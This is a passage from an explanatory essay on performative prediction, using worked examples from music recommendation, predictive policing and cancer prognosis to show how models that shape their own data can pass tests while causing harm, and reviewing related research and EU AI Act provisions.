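But the department would also have learned very little, because those two daily boxes would have contained only one or two target crimes a year, and an officer would not necessarily have been there at the time. Yahoo had millions of random visits and a response to each one. A department could combine boxes into large districts, which would give less detail, or randomize more patrols, which would divert more of them from the places with the highest forecasts. Randomizing only among places with similar forecasts would avoid almost all of that diversion but leave the neglected districts unexamined.

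Random selection is better suited to inspections than to police patrols. *Beyond Ads* (2021), which discusses learning algorithms in law and public policy, warns that inspectors could keep returning to the same facilities while visiting worse polluters less often. An inspector at a randomly chosen factory can check it against the rules and record whether it complies, while an officer who sees nothing on a randomly chosen street learns much less about how much crime happens there.

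The ethical case for random patrols is that residents of heavily policed neighborhoods already bear the burden of forecasts whose accuracy nobody can establish from patrol records. Spreading a small part of that burden across other neighborhoods could produce evidence for reducing it. The trials in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh all used randomization to allocate maps, methods or patrols, so it would not be new to policing.

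But a random patrol may take police away from a place where people are known to need protection. The trials mostly used places where someone expected crime. A fully random patrol would bring police attention to people for no reason connected with where they live. A police stop can end in an arrest or an injury, and residents cannot opt out, while an irrelevant article wastes only a few seconds.

A department could reduce the risk by telling officers on random patrols not to make extra stops. They would discover few hidden offenses, as in Pittsburgh, but the department could still use the patrols to help measure deterrence by comparing residents' reports from places with and without them. Useful data on drug possession would require officers to search people in randomly chosen places, which is very hard to justify, so leaving drug offenses out of the forecasts seems better. For burglary and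 assault, a repeated survey of victims would probably reveal more about unrecorded crime than random patrols, without exposing anyone to a police stop.

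## What a test before deployment can certify

Performative prediction is the mathematical study of models that change the data they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the field in 2020 with *Performative Prediction*, which replaces supervised learning's fixed data distribution with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. To know how a model will perform, an operator therefore needs to know how people will respond to it.

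### A forecast that doubles its own target

Suppose a music site displays a prediction of daily plays next to each new song. Without a displayed prediction, new songs average 10 plays a day. Listeners treat a high number as a recommendation, so when the site displays p,

average plays = 10 + p/2.

Before launch, the site fits a model to its past songs. The model predicts 10, which is correct on average for the held-out songs too, so it passes its test. After launch, new songs average 15. The site then retrains every month on the latest songs:

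| Displayed prediction | Resulting average | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The predictions approach 20, and the error halves each time. A model that predicts 20 passes every test on current data, although its own influence has doubled the number of plays. The test before launch correctly showed that songs average 10 plays when nobody sees a prediction, but after launch people saw the predictions.

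A different kind of test could have predicted the result. In a short trial, the site could display 8 next to some songs and 12 next to others, chosen at random. The two groups would average 14 and 16 plays, and the site could use those averages to work out the formula and see that retraining would lead to 20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes a general method of this kind, which estimates how the data respond to the model and then uses the estimate to choose a model. The trial would measure the response only to the numbers the site displayed, and only for as long as the trial ran.

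### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues call the model that predicts 20 performatively stable. No other model has a lower average loss (the penalty for errors) on the data that this model causes, so retraining produces the same model again. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants measure how strongly the data respond to the model and how strongly the model responds to the data:

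- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. In the song example, ε is 0.5.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. A large β means that a small shift in the data can pull hard on the fitted model.
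- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A large γ holds the best model in place when the data shift.

For a model that predicts one number and minimizes squared error, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which explains why the error halves in the example. If each predicted play added 1.5 plays instead of 0.5, the averages would grow without limit, from 25 to 47.5 to 81.25.

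Retraining can also fail to settle if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change the response. Suppose police patrol a street whenever the forecast probability of a burglary is at least one half, and a patrol always prevents the burglary that would otherwise happen. If the model predicts 1, police patrol the street and no burglary happens, so the retrained model predicts 0. Police then stay away, the burglary happens, and the next model predicts 1 again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that a stable model may not exist.

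Abrupt responses are common because people often act when a score crosses a threshold. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite Wisconsin schools that offered extra help to students who scored below a cutoff. Students' chances of graduating jumped at that cutoff. PredPol's maps also had a cutoff, so the convergence proof does not cover systems like it.

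### Stable models can be bad ones

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when the operator judges every candidate on the data that candidate would itself cause. Writing L(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D, the two definitions are:

- θ is stable if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.
- θ is optimal if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

An operator can check the first condition with data from the current model. Checking the second requires D(θ′), the data that each alternative model would have caused, and those data do not exist. In the song example, the stable model is also optimal if the site measures squared error. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ, and their formulas fit a site with two equal groups of users. Without influence from the model, one group clicks 70 percent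 of the time and the other 30 percent. A prediction moves the click rate 2 percentage points away from these rates for every 10 points it lies above or below 50 percent, in the same direction.

The stable model predicts 75 and 25 percent, exactly the rates it produces. The optimal model predicts 83 and 17 percent, while users click 77 and 23 percent of the time. Its predictions are off by almost 7 points, but its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because users with more extreme click rates are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the loss is low. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an overview of the field, distinguishes learning a pattern from steering the population. The optimal model does some of both.

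Users may also need steering. Suppose a site decides how heavily to promote jazz, on a scale from 0 to 1. Promotion at level θ brings a benefit of θ times listeners' interest, minus a penalty of θ²/2. Interest is 0.75θ, because people come to like what they hear. Full promotion therefore brings a benefit of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.5. But a site that retrains treats the current interest of 0.75 as fixed, so it cuts promotion to 0.75, the best level for that interest. Interest then falls to 0.56, the site cuts promotion to 0.56, and both shrink toward zero. At zero, nobody is interested in jazz and promoting it looks pointless in every test, although the site has reached its worst possible result. The jazz example is invented, but the algebra comes from Miller and colleagues, who use it to prove that a stable model can have the highest loss of any model even when retraining reliably converges.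 They compare stable models to echo chambers.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a similar problem with calibration, the requirement that events forecast at 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. In his example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less often if it is higher. If a forecaster picks randomly between 50 percent and a slightly higher number, the event happens half the time. These forecasts pass any calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, but they carry no information, and their average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

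Those two extreme forecasts are equally accurate, but the event happens 1 percent of the time under one and 99 percent of the time under the other. If the event is a heart attack, which forecast we choose matters far more than how accurate it is, and we can't use any measure of accuracy to choose between them.

### Effects that build up

In the original theory of performative prediction, the same model always causes the same data, whatever came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data also depend on the previous data, so a model's effects can persist and accumulate.

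Suppose half of the song site's popularity carries over from one month to the next:

average this month = 5 + (average last month)/2 + p/4.

Without a displayed prediction, the average stays at 10. If the site displays 10 every month, the average rises to 12.5, then 13.75, then 14.4, and approaches 15. The long-run effect is the same as before, but a one-month trial would show only half of it.

Memory can also make retraining run away when each model alone would be harmless. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is

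1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (prediction).

With ε = 0.6 and a starting outcome and prediction of 1, the outcome climbs to 4 and stays there if the operator never retrains. If the operator retrains after every round, the outcomes run 2.2, 3.6, 5.4, 7.4 and keep growing. Without the memory term, they would have settled at 2.5 under retraining. In this example, the outcome settles under retraining only if ε is below one half, whereas without memory it settles if ε is below 1. A test before deployment therefore has to include the retraining schedule, because an operator could test a fixed model for any length of time, see the outcome level off, and still start a runaway loop by switching on monthly retraining.

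A model can be highly accurate before the process has settled. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change their applications to get better scores, in three groups that react to new models at different speeds. Unless applicants responded very strongly, accuracy became high long before the model stopped changing. In one setting, the fastest group received about 2 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, but this difference later disappeared.

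These proofs apply only if the population responds according to a fixed rule and the response is weak enough. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify either condition, and recommend reading their guarantees as "conditional statements". They also judge each model by its loss after the population has fully adjusted to it, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls long-term performative risk. An operator who replaces the model every few weeks may never observe that loss.

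### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work drops most of the assumptions about how people respond. Farina and Perdomo prove in the paper on online algorithms that an operator can always reach stability by choosing at random among several models. The models can come from any learning method with low regret, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps. If the total regret after T rounds is R, choosing uniformly at random among the T models is within R/T of stability, however abruptly people respond. In the burglary example, the department would switch at random between forecasts just above and just below one half, and patrol on about half of the days.

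The earlier methods assumed that the response to a model is weak and smooth, which Farina and Perdomo (2026) call "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. Their procedure reduces the number of models an operator must try on real users to roughly d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters in the model and δ is the tolerance. In the worst case, no method can do much better when δ is very small. The reduction matters because, as they point out, a platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, the procedure is practical for a model with ten parameters but not for one with millions.

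A predictive policing model can be stable even when it sends every patrol to one district. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, once all patrols go to district A, every discovered incident comes from A. A model that predicts exactly this makes no errors on the data it causes, so it is stable. Farina and Perdomo write that stability prevents a runaway feedback loop, but by this they mean endless retraining to keep up with changing data, not the concentration of patrols in one district.

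*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that finding an optimal model requires much stricter conditions than finding a stable one. Miller and colleagues proved that the problem becomes convex, with a single lowest point, if the data meet a technical condition and ε is below γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining.

Other papers study what an operator can conclude from its data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, from the whole population of possible users. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted because of the predictions, while everyone else does the opposite. The more a model changes the world, the less an operator can learn about the world from its data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also accounts for changes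 that would have happened anyway. If the song site's average rises from 15 to 17, the prediction may have caused the increase or listeners may have more free time in summer, and retraining will follow the rise in both cases.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) comes closest to offering a certificate that stays valid after deployment. Its method adjusts a model in stages and keeps a chosen measure of risk under a proven limit at every stage, even though the predictions change the outcomes. The paper tests the method on predicting credit default. Because the guarantee depends on repeated adjustment, one test before launch cannot provide it.

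### How a harmful model can pass later tests

Repeating a test after deployment does not help if the test measures only how well predictions match outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and then treats only patients with a good forecast, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

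To illustrate what a later test would find, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. In the slow-growing group, 60 would survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40 would survive six months with treatment and 20 without.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
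| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance of ranking a survivor above a non-survivor | 60 percent | 71 percent |

The last row is the AUC, a standard score for medical models (ties count as half). Twenty more patients have died, and the score has improved because the two groups differ more.

The model would at first fail a calibration test, since it predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20 percent survive. If the hospital responds by retraining, the new model predicts 20 percent and passes. The low survival rate then looks like a fact about the disease and a good reason not to treat these patients.

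van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a useful model should fail this calibration test. In their setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any patient's chances. Ranking scores can mislead in the other direction as well. If a hospital starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls, which might persuade the hospital to withdraw a model that is saving lives. The proofs cover a single yes-or-no characteristic and a treatment rule with a cutoff, so real cases will be less clear-cut.

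*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a mistake can last. Suppose a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. If the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, none of them receive it. The machines may later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital's records would not show this because none of them were treated with ECMO.

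To detect harm, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with what would have happened without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which only a random selection of caregivers has access to the model. A hospital can run such a trial before adopting the model generally. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticize guidance from US and European medical regulators for concentrating on predictive performance, which would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example.

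### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Some researchers want to replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding three parts to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it will not. The proof holds relative to the world model, so the paper's definition requires that model to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification.

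The song site shows how important this requirement is. Suppose the specification requires average plays to stay below 16, perhaps because the servers can't handle more, and the site starts with the model that predicts 10.

- If the world model assumes that displayed predictions have no effect, plays stay at 10 and the verifier can prove that the site is safe.
- If the world model includes listeners' response but assumes that the site will never retrain, plays rise to 15 and the verifier can still prove that the site is safe.
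- If the world model includes both the response and monthly retraining, plays approach 20 and the proof fails.

The logic is valid in all three cases, but only the third covers the feedback loop. The second is the easiest mistake to make, because its world model includes the system's influence on people and omits only people's influence on the next version of the system.

Because nobody can model human behavior exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviors and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the site knows only that each displayed play adds between 0 and 0.6 plays, the worst long-run average is 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25. The site can then guarantee that plays will never exceed 25, but not that they will stay below 16. If the response could be 1 or more, it can't guarantee any limit. The strength of the certificate depends on how well someone has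 measured the response, which simulations of patrols had to assume.

Tests have the same limitation, but it is harder to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without human intervention, which suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. A world model has to include an explicit assumption about other drivers' behavior, which an auditor can question, whereas the test leaves that assumption unstated. This is an advantage of their approach for feedback loops, provided the auditor thinks to question the assumption.

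They also give a formula for cases where the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most q per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 0.1 percent chance of error per day, a one-year guarantee holds with a probability of at least 69 percent. But q has to be an upper limit for the whole period. As a system's influence accumulates, the world moves further from the conditions in which the model was checked, so an estimate of q from the first month may be too low for the twelfth.

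Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model's assumptions while the system runs, and switching to a safer backup when they fail. A monitor that only compared the song site's predictions with its plays would miss the site's influence, because both numbers would be 20. To detect that influence, it would need data from randomly chosen songs shown without a prediction. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, and that errors in feedback can persist through later updates.

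### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must mitigate any such loops. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, although police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

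Neither duty has much practical force yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems used in law enforcement, credit and education, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is now in 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 15, but it covers the same high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

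| Duty | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit feedback loops (AI Act, Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning | Postponed to December 2027 or 2028 |
| Monitor performance after sale (AI Act, Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Little practical effect until the same dates |
| Do not predict individual offending from profiling alone (AI Act, Article 5) | Anyone who sells or uses such a system | Applies |
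| Assess systemic risks every year (Digital Services Act) | The largest platforms and search engines | Applies |

The ban in Article 5 covers predictions that a person will commit a crime, but only those based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A vendor could argue that a list like Chicago's, which counted arrests and shootings, was not based on profiling alone. The amending regulation added prohibitions that took effect on December 2, 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

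Article 15 will leave gaps even after it starts to apply. The Act's list of high-risk police uses concentrates on assessments of people and evidence and does not clearly include forecasts of where crime will happen, so the clause might not cover a system like PredPol. The clause also covers only systems that continue to learn after release. The radiotherapy model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example does not, yet it changes the outcomes a hospital would later use to evaluate it or train its successor.

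The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the effects of their recommender systems on elections, public debate and users' well-being. They must also do so before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A year is long enough for some slow effects to appear, but the law does not require platforms to keep a group of users off a new system. Without such a group, a platform can base every assessment on data that its own recommender has shaped.
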